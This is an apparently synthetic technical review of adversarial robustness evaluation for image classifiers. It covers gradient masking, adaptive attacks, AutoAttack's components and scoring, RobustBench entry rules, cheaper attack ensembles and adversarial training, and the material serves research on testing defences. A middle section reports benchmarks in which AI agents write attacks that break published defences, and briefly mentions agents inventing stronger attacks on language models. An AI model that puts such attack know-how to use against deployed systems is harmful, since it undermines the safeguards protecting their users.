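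| Defence | Masking | Dataset and budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | Shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Detecting unusual distances to neighbouring images | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Switching off network units at random | Random | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
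| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

The two ℓ2 budgets are scaled by the number of pixels, so they are not comparable with those in other papers. Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network, is the defence that was only partly broken. Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist among the images its generator can produce, so a perfect version of the defence would fail. The real version replaces images imprecisely, which incidentally makes some of the attacks fail.

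Both of the defences that do not mask their gradients are forms of adversarial training. The cascade version trains a second network partly on adversarial examples made for a first. It is weak, but its designers did not overstate its robustness, as they claimed only 16% accuracy under attack.

Gradient masking can also undermine adversarial training. With thermometer encoding added, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' network achieved without the encoding. If the encoding weakens the attack used in training, the network never learns to resist strong adversarial examples.

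### What an adaptive attack changes

Athalye and colleagues recommend testing every new defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. The attacker keeps the same budget and test images but can change the function used to compute gradients, the loss to maximise and the search method.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, and Tramèr and colleagues asked whether these evaluations were good enough. They picked thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading conferences, taking only one when several shared an idea, and reported on every one. They bypassed all thirteen, of which twelve were for images and one was for speech recognition. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of them.

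| Defence | ℓ∞ budget | Original evaluation | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | about 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup inference, adversarially trained | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

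The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to disrupt the gradients that attacks rely on. In each layer, the network keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs survive. The loss then consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the gradient on one plateau is no guide to the loss on the next. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope.

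For the defence based on error-correcting codes, removing the unstable operations at the end of the network and switching to the margin loss were enough to bring accuracy below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, brought it below 5%.

Other defences try to detect adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly, and the attacker's choice of loss matters most against these defences. One detector adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift in an unusual way. It catches PGD examples because PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, and it catches examples with the smallest possible change because noise easily returns them to their original class. The designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a change that gave the image the same logits as an ordinary image from another class.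 The detector then caught at most 17% of the examples, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

Ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, can be broken without any special technique. Its designers tested it with ten small PGD steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Three repeats lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, reduced it to zero. The original attack had stopped too early, and the defence had not obviously masked its gradients.

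The hardest case was asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains a separate detector for each class. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought it would withstand attack, because it showed no signs of gradient masking and its designers had written a sensible adaptive attack. But the designers' loss rewarded raising the score of any wrong class, even if the correct class's score rose just as much and the prediction did not change. Targeting one wrong class at a time fixed this and cut accuracy from 55% to 37%, with the detectors set to wrongly reject 5% of ordinary images.

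The three defences that kept substantial accuracy all involved adversarial training, which probably accounts for most of the accuracy that remained. Mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, kept 43.9% accuracy, while its underlying network scored 42.5% without the blending. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, kept 32%, although the same network design reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the ideas behind these defences may still have merit, but say that showing this would require a strong adaptive evaluation.

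### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed attack procedure, but it applies less clearly to an AI agent that can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents on 75 defences. Of these, 51 are research code from published work, and 24 are tidy versions written as exercises for a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

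In the first round of tests, the most successful agent on research code was built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, then obtained gradients for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and broke 11 with a many-step attack. Masked gradients were a large part of the difficulty. In one case the agent could not differentiate a step, so it made up a gradient from the sum of the pixel values, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When an attack failed because the gradients pointed in a bad direction, the agent never found the right fix. Old software was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written in version 1 of the TensorFlow programming library.

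Later tests, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published in July 2025, gave higher scores.

| Agent | Research code broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. Agents may still be unable to reach 100%, because some of the defences may be truly robust. AutoAttack itself would fail the benchmark's test on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, because it leaves the network with just over half of its clean accuracy. An agent can also succeed against a simplified or badly tuned copy of a defence without refuting the original.

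*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invented attacks stronger than more than 30 existing methods, though against language models rather than image classifiers.

### Standard tests or adaptive ones

Adaptive attacks take experts time to design, and their results depend on the attacker's skill and patience. If one defence keeps 45% accuracy under attack and another keeps 40%, the second may be weaker, or its attacker may have tried harder. Croce and Hein argue that this makes new defences very difficult to judge, and that even researchers who try to follow the published guidelines get their evaluations wrong. They therefore propose AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every network, as a minimum test rather than a conclusive one. It gave lower accuracy than the original evaluation for 48 of 49 networks without random components, by more than 10 points in 13 cases.

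A fixed test is reliable only for some kinds of defence, so RobustBench, which ranks classifiers using AutoAttack, excludes those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness and those that run an optimisation loop on each image. These exclusions correspond closely to shattered, random and vanishing gradients. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but consider it worse to publish scores that may be far too high.

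The k-winners-take-all defence shows that a fixed test can overestimate robustness. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one network. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50% and triggered its black-box warning, and restarting the black-box attack 30 times lowered it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack left 0.16% on a network with the same defence. AutoAttack's standard score showed that the original claim was wrong, but it would still have led a reader to believe that the network had some robustness.

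However, tailored attacks are not always stronger. Croce and Hein attacked two ME-Net classifiers with a version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness. It reduced the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 32% under Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack. It reduced the other classifier's accuracy to 18.2%, compared with 15% under the tailored attack. The comparison is rough because the samples and possibly the networks differed, but neither approach was clearly better.

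An evaluator can use both kinds of attack and keep the lowest score. RobustBench does this by listing the lowest accuracy from any known attack beside the AutoAttack score. Ranking networks by their lowest score is still not quite fair, because a network that more people attack will tend to look worse. The dispute matters much less for ordinary adversarially trained networks. By 2021, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had been a public target for years, and the two best attacks on its own leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points.

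## AutoAttack and other ensembles of attacks

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed test of robustness that combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image, and one tries random changes without using gradients. Some of the attacks fail badly on some networks, but Croce and Hein found that at least one of the four always worked well.

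### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD avoids the problems of a fixed step size by starting with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and halving them when progress slows. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

Let xᵏ be the image after k steps, η the current step size and Π the projection back inside the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step has two parts:

z = Π(xᵏ + η · sign(∇L(xᵏ)))

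xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + 0.75(z − xᵏ) + 0.25(xᵏ − xᵏ⁻¹))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum stops the attack from changing direction too abruptly while its steps are still large.

The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together towards the end. In a run of 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

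- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps must raise the loss, or the attack halves its step size. The second condition detects attacks that cycle without making progress. An attack that kept repeating three small rises in the loss followed by one large fall would always pass the first condition.

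After each halving of the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found. A run therefore explores widely at first and then refines its best result. In the one-pixel example, PGD with steps of ε/4 moved back and forth between 0.5ε and 0.75ε. Ignoring momentum, halving the step size once moves the attack from 0.5ε to 0.625ε, where the gain is 0.359ε², almost the maximum of 0.36ε².

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, giving each attack 100 steps and five restarts. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. On average, it lowered robust accuracy only slightly further than the most dependable version of PGD did, to 54.00% rather than 54.84%. Auto-PGD lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where PGD with very large steps did best.

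### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD first on cross-entropy and then on the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that large logits cannot flatten. Sort the logits from highest to lowest and call them z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on. Let z_y be the logit of the correct class and z_t that of a wrong class that the attacker has chosen as a target. Then:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

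targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The numerator of each fraction is a margin, and the denominator measures how spread out the logits are. Multiplying every logit by the same number scales both equally, so the ratio stays the same. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither. The table shows this for four classes, with the correct class first and the target second.

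| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss towards the target | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.36 | −1 | −1/3.5 = −0.286 |
| 400, 300, 100, 0 | 4×10⁻⁴⁴ | −100 | −100/350 = −0.286 |
| 14, 13, 11, 10 | 0.36 | −1 | −1/3.5 = −0.286 |

Cross-entropy and its gradient are both nearly zero in the second row. The DLR loss and its gradient are the same on all three networks, so the attack takes the same steps on each.

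The targeted version averages the third- and fourth-highest logits in its denominator to keep the loss from becoming constant. If the target were the class with the third-highest logit and the denominator were simply z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, the loss would be −(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), which is always −1 and has zero gradient.

The margin loss also works with large logits in many cases, but it is less reliable than the DLR loss. On the 43 networks, it gave robust accuracies up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and at most 5 points lower.

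### FAB and Square Attack

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) ignores the budget while it searches. It looks for the smallest change that makes the network answer wrongly, and AutoAttack counts a success if that change turns out to be within ε. FAB estimates the distance to the boundary between two classes by treating their logits as straight-line functions of the image. Under ℓ∞ the estimate is

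distance ≈ (z_y − z_t) / (|d₁| + … + |dₙ|)

where d₁, …, dₙ are the entries of the gradient of z_y − z_t. If the logits differ by 2 and the sizes of the entries add up to 100, the boundary is about 0.02 away, or 5/255. FAB moves to the estimated boundary, computes the gradient again, and shifts its point back towards the original image to keep the change small. Multiplying the logits by 100 does not affect the estimate, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow together.

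Square Attack needs only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients have no effect on it. It changes the colours inside a randomly placed square, keeps the new image if the loss gets worse for the network, and tries again. The first squares cover most of the image, and later ones are much smaller.

| Component | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps |
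| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. An image on which every attack fails goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack needs different settings for networks with random components. For these networks, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the network. Croce and Hein leave out FAB because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo the attack.

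### Worst-case scoring

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail on it. The combined score therefore cannot be higher than the lowest of the four separate scores.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five networks that Croce and Hein tested. The first is the k-winners-take-all defence of Xiao and colleagues (2020), which makes the loss discontinuous, and the other four are adversarially trained. Croce and Hein used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, just under 8/255, for the first network and the usual ℓ∞ budgets for the others.

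| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| CIFAR-100 network | 53.83 | 20.57 | 18.98 | 19.24 | 23.57 | 18.95 |
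| ImageNet network | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |

The k-winners-take-all network classified 7,928 of the 10,000 test images correctly. FAB succeeded on none of these, so an evaluator who used FAB alone would have called the network perfectly robust. Square Attack succeeded on all but 2,044. The other attacks succeeded on 194 of those, leaving 1,850 images, or 18.50% of the test set, that the network classified correctly under every attack.

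Averaging the four scores would have given 43%, which doesn't measure robustness against a real attacker, who needs only one method to succeed. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark of attacks and defences.

Combining the attacks matters much less on the adversarially trained networks, where the four together lower accuracy by at most 0.24 points beyond the strongest single attack. The ensemble is useful there mainly because the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which attack will work best.

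### The test of 49 networks

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. For 48 of them, AutoAttack measured a lower accuracy than the published figure. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, and more than 30 for eight of those. The largest was for an MNIST network, which fell from a published 64.25% to zero. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, but the original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, about 19 times as many as AutoAttack takes.

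The second column of the next table shows the number of networks on which each attack, used alone, gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The third shows the largest gap between the accuracy under that attack and the accuracy under the best attack on the same network.

| Component | Below the published figure | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
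| Auto-PGD on targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The targeted DLR attack was most often the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Square Attack was strongest on MNIST, where it beat the published figure for all nine networks. One possible reason is that the MNIST budget of 0.3 is large, so the gradient at one point may not predict the loss well elsewhere in the allowed range.

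These results are strong evidence that evaluations before 2020 were often too weak. They are weaker evidence that AutoAttack's estimates of robust accuracy are close to the true values, because an estimate can be far below the earlier ones and still be too high.

### Targeted attacks and the number of classes

An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class seems most promising at each step. If it cannot make the classifier predict that class, the run may fail even though another wrong class was reachable. A targeted attack fixes one wrong class per run, so runs with different targets search in several directions.

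Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack reduced accuracy more than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks. The accuracy of the ImageNet network trained for ℓ∞ robustness was 32.0% under the untargeted attack and 27.7% under the targeted one. For one CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 48.41% and 35.93%. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack because it had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five. On MNIST, untargeted attacks were usually stronger.

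Targeting also affects how much computation FAB needs. The untargeted version computes the gradient of every logit at every step, which means 1,000 gradients on ImageNet. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct class and one target class, so the computation it needs does not depend on the number of classes.

AutoAttack's nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 9 of 999 on ImageNet. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) criticises AutoAttack for choosing them by the network's confidence, because a class with a high score is not always the easiest to reach. Suppose one wrong class trails the correct one by 2, with gradient entries that add up to 100, and another trails by 3, with entries that add up to 200. By FAB's formula, the second class is closer, at a distance of 0.015 compared with 0.02 for the first, although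 its score is lower. The MALT attack chooses targets by assuming that the network is almost linear over moderate distances. On the robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks tested, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and some others, and it ran five times faster on ImageNet.

### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench's three entry conditions exclude classifiers with zero gradients, randomness or optimisation loops, and Croce and colleagues give practical reasons for each. If gradients are zero, an evaluator must use black-box attacks, which tend to be weaker, or design a workaround that is hard to standardise. If a network's output for the same image can vary, the definition of robust accuracy changes, and random noise in the gradients weakens standard attacks. Computing gradients through an optimisation loop is difficult or requires an extremely large amount of computation.

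Entrants must also have a public paper and give the organisers the trained network, which can stay private. The organisers then run AutoAttack on it themselves. They temporarily accept some entries without the network, but mark them as unverified and may remove them.

The conditions make the scores more comparable, but they exclude some defences, such as randomised ones, so the leaderboard cannot be used to judge whether those are better than adversarial training. Croce and colleagues say they will drop conditions if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences appear, and will replace AutoAttack if another attack with no settings to tune consistently beats it on many networks using similar compute.

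### The cost and where it goes

AutoAttack is slow, and it is slowest on the most robust networks, because an image that resists every attack has to go through all four. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single V100 graphics processor to test the top two CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. On average, AutoAttack needed 5,810 forward passes per image for a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy and 2,456 for a CIFAR-100 network with 31.13%. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that testing a network this way often takes longer than training it.

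AutoAttack seems to gain very little from most of that time. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) added its components one at a time and measured the results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tested three adversarially trained networks and one with hidden gradients. The table covers one of the three and the network with hidden gradients. It shows the share of images broken at 8/255 and the average number of forward and backward passes per image.

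| Attacks used | Adversarially trained: broken | Passes | Hidden gradients: broken | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 65.6% | 142 |
| + targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 76.7% | 610 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 76.7% | 1,210 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.3% | 1,766 |

On one adversarially trained network, FAB and Square Attack accounted for 78% of the passes and broke no further images. The results were nearly the same on the other two adversarially trained networks. Random starting points changed the final result by no more than 0.2 points on any of the three.

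This experiment used only 1,000 images, so it could miss an attack that breaks one image in several thousand. But its results agree with the separate scores that Pan and colleagues report for two CIFAR-10 networks. The networks' accuracies were 67.78% and 67.35% under targeted DLR alone, and 67.73% and 67.31% under the full ensemble. The other three attacks together broke only five more of the 10,000 images on the first network and four more on the second.

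There is a fairly good case for dropping FAB, but dropping Square Attack is riskier because it broke almost 10% of the images on the network with hidden gradients after all the other attacks had failed. An evaluator usually does not know beforehand whether a network hides its gradients, and AutoAttack's warning about such networks depends on Square Attack. Running Square Attack on a small sample of the images that survive the other attacks might be a sensible way to reduce computation.

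Using fewer images and shorter runs also saves time. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested CIFAR networks on a fixed quarter of the test images, cut gradient steps from 100 to 40, and left out FAB. Wang estimates that this raised scores by about 0.5 points compared with RobustBench.

That figure is only a rough guide. Pan and colleagues report full AutoAttack scores for five of the same networks, and the shortened test's scores differ from those by up to 0.6 points in either direction. Chance alone could explain these differences, since testing on a random 2,500 of the 10,000 test images gives a standard error of about 0.8 points when accuracy is near 70%. Comparisons within Wang's paper are safer because every network was tested on the same images with the same settings, but a difference of half a point is enough to change the order of adjacent networks on a leaderboard.

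### The constraint relaxation attack

Pan and colleagues found a much cheaper attack that also gives slightly lower scores. Their constraint relaxation (CR) attack lets the image leave the budget for a while during the search. It works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary PGD attack, and choose as targets the wrong classes with the highest probabilities on the altered image. The number of targets grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes.
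2. For each target, start again from the original image and take up to 150 steps, in five blocks of 30. The step size is ε/2 in the first block and halves with each new block.
3. In the first ten steps of a block, let the change reach ε plus the step size. With a budget of 8/255, the limit is 12/255 in the first block and 10/255 in the second.
4. At the 21st step, tighten the limit to ε minus the step size, so 4/255 in the first block. This acts as a partial restart. For all other steps, the limit is ε.
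5. After every step, clip a copy of the image to the real budget, and stop if the copy fools the network.

The attack tests only the clipped copy, so its successful perturbations stay within the same budget as AutoAttack's. Searching outside the budget may help the attack get past a low point in the loss where it would otherwise get stuck.

The attack restarts up to five times, but after the first run it continues only with images that came close to being misclassified. This saves a lot of computation on images that are very hard to break.

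The CR attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench networks: 54 of 60 on CIFAR-10, 28 of 30 on CIFAR-100 and 13 of 15 on ImageNet. On average, it needed 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. The drop in accuracy was usually small. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the test fell from 73.71% to 73.59%, and the largest drop among the 50 networks with published details was 0.71 percentage points.

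Such small differences could be luck, so Pan and colleagues took 18 images that the CR attack had broken on one network and AutoAttack had not, and ran AutoAttack on them 100 times with different random seeds. AutoAttack failed on ten of the images every time and broke each of the other eight in between 5% and 47% of the runs. The CR attack therefore finds some examples that AutoAttack misses even after many runs, though part of the CR attack's lead on that network would disappear if AutoAttack had more tries.

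The attack's savings in computation more likely come from trying fewer targets, stopping as soon as an image is misclassified and giving up early on the hardest images than from relaxing the budget. Even without the relaxed budget, the attack nearly matched AutoAttack, leaving accuracies of 73.71%, 72.12% and 71.61% on the three most robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 73.71%, 72.08% and 71.59% for AutoAttack.

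The CR attack uses only gradients, and RobustBench's conditions had already excluded many of the networks on which such attacks fail. It seems a good replacement for AutoAttack's gradient attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it can't fully replace the ensemble because it has nothing like Square Attack to reveal hidden gradients.

### Other ensembles and losses

Researchers have tried to improve on AutoAttack almost since it appeared. In 2022, *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* criticised its massive number of iterations, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* used a program to choose the attacks in an ensemble. The program built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as its test case. On 45 leading networks from RobustBench, including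 some for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, these ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack and another ensemble in all but one case, and in 29 cases they gave the lowest accuracy known at the time.

A better loss can strengthen an attack without adding any steps. Xie and colleagues use the probability margin, which is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the correct class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two gradients, one that lowers the correct class's probability and one that raises the leading wrong class's probability. On 29 of the top networks on RobustBench, an attack with this loss beat other single attacks. Unlike DLR, however, this loss has a gradient that vanishes on very confident networks, as cross-entropy's does.

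*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes a loss that reduces rounding errors in the gradient. It builds on an earlier loss that divides all the logits by the gap between the two highest, treats that gap as a constant, and then computes cross-entropy. Logits of 400, 300 and 100 become 4, 3 and 1, so the gradient no longer rounds to zero. The 2025 loss adds a scaling factor chosen to minimize rounding errors. It produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

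In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack, besides being slow, tests only one perturbation budget at a time, doesn't show how much further another attack might lower robust accuracy, and doesn't let evaluators use less computation for a rougher estimate or more for a better one. Their alternative uses attacks that, like FAB, find the smallest change to each image that causes a misclassification. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the fraction of images for which that change is larger than the budget.

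They first run a large pool of attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image. This gives the lowest curve of accuracy against budget that the pool can produce. They then score each attack, or set of attacks, by how close its own curve comes:

index = (B − A) / (B − A*)

Here A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area under the pool's best curve, and B is the area that would remain if no attack succeeded. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and the pool breaks every image within a budget of 0.10, so B is 0.090. If A* is 0.040 and A is 0.042, the index is 0.048/0.050, or 0.96. A program builds the ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever attack, or longer run of an attack, improves the average index most per extra query.

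Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences that they had not used to build the ensembles. Under ℓ2, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under ℓ1, which limits the sum of all the changes, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, the most common threat model, it did so on at most 10, and AutoAttack did better on the other three. The index covers all perturbation budgets at once, so a better index does not guarantee a lower accuracy at 8/255. It also measures distance from the best attack in the pool, which may itself be far from the true worst case.

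### A defence that fits the test

Designers can tailor a defence to a popular fixed test, intentionally or not. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives every real class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. During training, the network learns to classify an ordinary picture of a cat as "cat" and an adversarial one as "dummy cat". At test time, the defence converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so both answers count as correct.

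Standard attacks try to push the score of "cat" below that of some other class. The easiest other class to reach is "dummy cat", which is just where the defence wants adversarial examples to go. To succeed, the attacker must push down both scores at once. DAWA does this with a weighted sum of two losses, one for the real class and one for its dummy. The weight on the real class is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_real − z_dummy)))

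and the dummy gets 1 − w. If c is 2 and the real class's logit is 1 higher than the dummy's, w is 0.88, so the attack concentrates on the real class. When the dummy takes the lead, the emphasis switches.

The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for three kinds of adversarial training combined with dummy classes. DAWA here runs for 1,000 steps and targets different wrong classes in turn.

| Base training method | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-10: DAWA | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: DAWA |
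|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

On the first CIFAR-10 network, a simpler version of DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result after three steps and reduced robust accuracy to 32.01% after 100. More computing time would probably not have helped AutoAttack, because it was optimizing the wrong objective.

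As described, the defence has ordinary gradients, gives the same answer every time and runs no optimisation loop, so RobustBench's three conditions would not exclude it. The attacks that beat AutoAttack on ordinary adversarially trained networks usually do so by a few tenths of a point, but AutoAttack's error on this defence was as large as 29 points. AutoAttack's scores are therefore much more trustworthy for networks that differ only in how they were trained than for networks that also change what an answer means.

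## Full adversarial training

Most of the robust networks in the preceding sections come from some version of full adversarial training, which usually uses PGD to attack the training images.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the highest loss that any allowed change can cause:

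minimise over w: the average over training images of [ max over allowed δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the network, and the outer minimisation is training. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. For example, if the worst-case cross-entropy is below 0.69, the correct class has a probability above 50% after every allowed change. Weaker attacks need no separate treatment, because the changes they find belong to the same allowed set.

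In practice, PGD stands in for the inner maximisation, and training repeats this loop:

1. Take a batch of training images, typically 128.
2. Run k steps of PGD from a random start while holding the weights fixed. This takes k gradient computations.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the finished adversarial examples with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower that loss. This takes one more.

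Each batch therefore needs k + 1 gradient computations, while ordinary training needs one. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so training took about 8 times as much computation on CIFAR-10 and 41 times as much on MNIST. With the ten steps now common on CIFAR-10, 200 epochs (passes through the training set) require about 860,000 gradient computations instead of 78,000. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack within a batch, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

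Step 3 treats the adversarial examples as fixed, although new weights would change which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial training examples still fell steadily.

### When the inner search is poor

Protection against weaker attacks depends on training with an attack that finds close to the maximum loss. The loss an attack finds is only a lower bound on that maximum, so training can reduce it while the maximum stays high. For example, when a network is trained on FGSM examples of a one-pixel image, FGSM always changes the pixel by −ε or ε, so the network can learn to have a low loss at those two points and a high loss between them.

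When Madry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness to PGD. With small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, and FGSM was a reasonable attack to train on in those cases.

PGD training has a milder version of the same problem. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps was clearly less accurate under AutoAttack than under a seven-step attack.

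### Network capacity

Even a perfect inner search does not help if the network is too small to fit the examples. A robust classifier has to separate whole boxes of allowed images rather than single points, which generally requires a more complicated boundary between the classes.

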